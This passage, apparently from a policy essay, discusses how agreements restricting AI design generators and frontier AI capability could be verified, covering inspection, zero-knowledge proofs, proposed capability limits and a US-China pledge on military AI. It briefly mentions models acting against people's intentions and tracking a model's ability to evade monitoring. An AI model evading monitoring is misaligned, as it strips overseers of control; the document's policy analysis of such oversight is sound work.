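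A neutral inspector could also report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector. Iraq had good reason not to in the 1990s, because the CIA had infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams there.

Other researchers think the main obstacle is getting states to want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be willing to make a deal before it matters whether they can enforce one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that the United States' aims differ so much from those of China and Russia that meaningful arms control is impossible. The naval treaties give this objection some support. The agreement ended because Japan no longer wanted it, even though monitoring had been good enough for Japan's rivals to keep it going.

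### Checking a product and checking a search

Suppose two states agree that their design generators may propose only modular machines made of standard parts. An inspector could check a finished machine by taking it apart and comparing the parts with a list. Inspecting a civilian pump this way would reveal little of military value, but an inspector who can trace how a missile works may also learn how to defeat it. Restricting weapons to inspectable designs therefore worsens the conflict between openness and secrecy, because each inspection reveals more.

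A state would find it much harder to show that its generator had searched only permitted designs than to show that a product conforms. Inspecting the product would not be enough, because the state could search without limits and then build only designs that conform, or rewrite a forbidden design in permitted parts. The inspector would need the generator or a full record of its search. Either could expose the state's military requirements, such as the radar frequencies an aircraft has to evade, along with every design the generator considered. Even with a complete record, the inspector could not rule out a second generator running elsewhere.

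A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A state could in principle use one to prove that a recorded design search followed the rules, but the inspector would still need some assurance that the record was genuine.

If a restriction is meant to let reviewers understand the machine, inspecting the machine is mostly enough. But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for keeping human models out of a generator depends on what the generator has learned, which inspecting its designs cannot establish.

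### What inspectors of AI could check

Research on verifying AI agreements deals mainly with large-scale development, such as training a powerful model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible. They think physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often substitute for these tools.

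*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) presents methods that preserve confidentiality as particularly promising, but describes the methods available so far as being at an early stage. Data centres may be hidden or dispersed, and finding one does not by itself establish what its computers are doing. Examining the AI products that a country releases would miss any violations it keeps private.

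These methods would work even less well for many design generators. The USC search for wireless chip layouts took less than half a day, so a similar search for a military radio would not need a data centre large enough for anyone to notice.

Generators also have both civilian and military uses. The same program might design a pump for a waterworks and one for a submarine. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles but would have meant giving up the civilian value of motor vehicles. States could likewise restrict all generators, civilian and military. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what each generator was for, but civilian industries would suffer the full loss in performance.

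### Military exemptions

Existing AI law mostly does not address military competition between states. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. If someone also uses such a system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes matters of national defence. A government that wanted to restrict military design generators would therefore need separate rules, and these laws would not require its rivals to adopt the same ones.

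### Proposals to limit AI capability

Recent proposals for shared limits would cap how capable AI systems can become, not restrict what kinds of design they can produce. A system within such a limit could still propose a circuit that nobody understands. But both kinds of limit raise the same problems of measurement and checking.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

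OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity rises and falls with "loss", the measure developers use during training.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed this measure the week before, in an article that gave OpenAI's figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to that article on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own figures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

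- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
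- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model will act against people's intentions.

The naval treaties had similar problems. Standard displacement, their measure of ship size, left out fuel, governments understated their ships' displacement, and limits on battleships led navies to build more cruisers. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to exploit than one, but each additional measure would require companies to reveal more.

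Companies already face this conflict between openness and secrecy. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to the company's internal systems and data. These evaluators would act as the neutral inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Governments may find it harder to agree on such inspectors, since OpenAI notes that countries have a growing interest in having the most capable systems.

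### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted American AI companies to keep their technological lead.

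Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that doesn't. It also doesn't restrict the design of weapons, so a person could approve an attack by a drone whose design no one understands.

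### Whether armed forces would want restrictions anyway

The pessimistic view is that states would break any restriction on design generators to gain a military advantage. A footbridge company whose designs are 10% worse loses some contracts, but a warship whose guns reach 27 km may never get to fire at a faster one whose guns reach 30 km. As in the race models, each side might accept more danger to avoid falling behind. Japan's decision to build the Yamato supports this view, as do the overweight ships built by countries that still officially observed the limits.

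Armed forces have their own reasons to want equipment they can understand. Mechanics have to repair it far from the factory, often with parts from other damaged machines. Safety officers have to certify that a missile won't explode in storage. An opaque guidance system may also have a weakness that its owner learns about only when an enemy exploits it.

Some militaries already restrict their designs for such reasons. NATO countries use common sizes of ammunition so that they can supply each other. Since 2019, US law has required major new weapons programmes to use modular designs with open interfaces "to the maximum extent practicable", largely so that the armed forces can upgrade parts separately and buy them from competing suppliers. The word "practicable" lets a programme put performance first, and the inside of each module can still be opaque.

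These restrictions can also lapse without pressure from an enemy. The US Department of Defense began requiring a single programming language, Ada, in the 1980s, partly to make its software more reliable and easier to maintain. It dropped the requirement in 1997, when commercial software written in other languages was improving quickly.

A state that restricts its own generators for its own benefit doesn't need to inspect its rivals or reveal anything to them, so it avoids the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe. But its reviewers would mainly look for hazards to its own forces, and would have much less reason to reject a weapon for endangering people in other countries.
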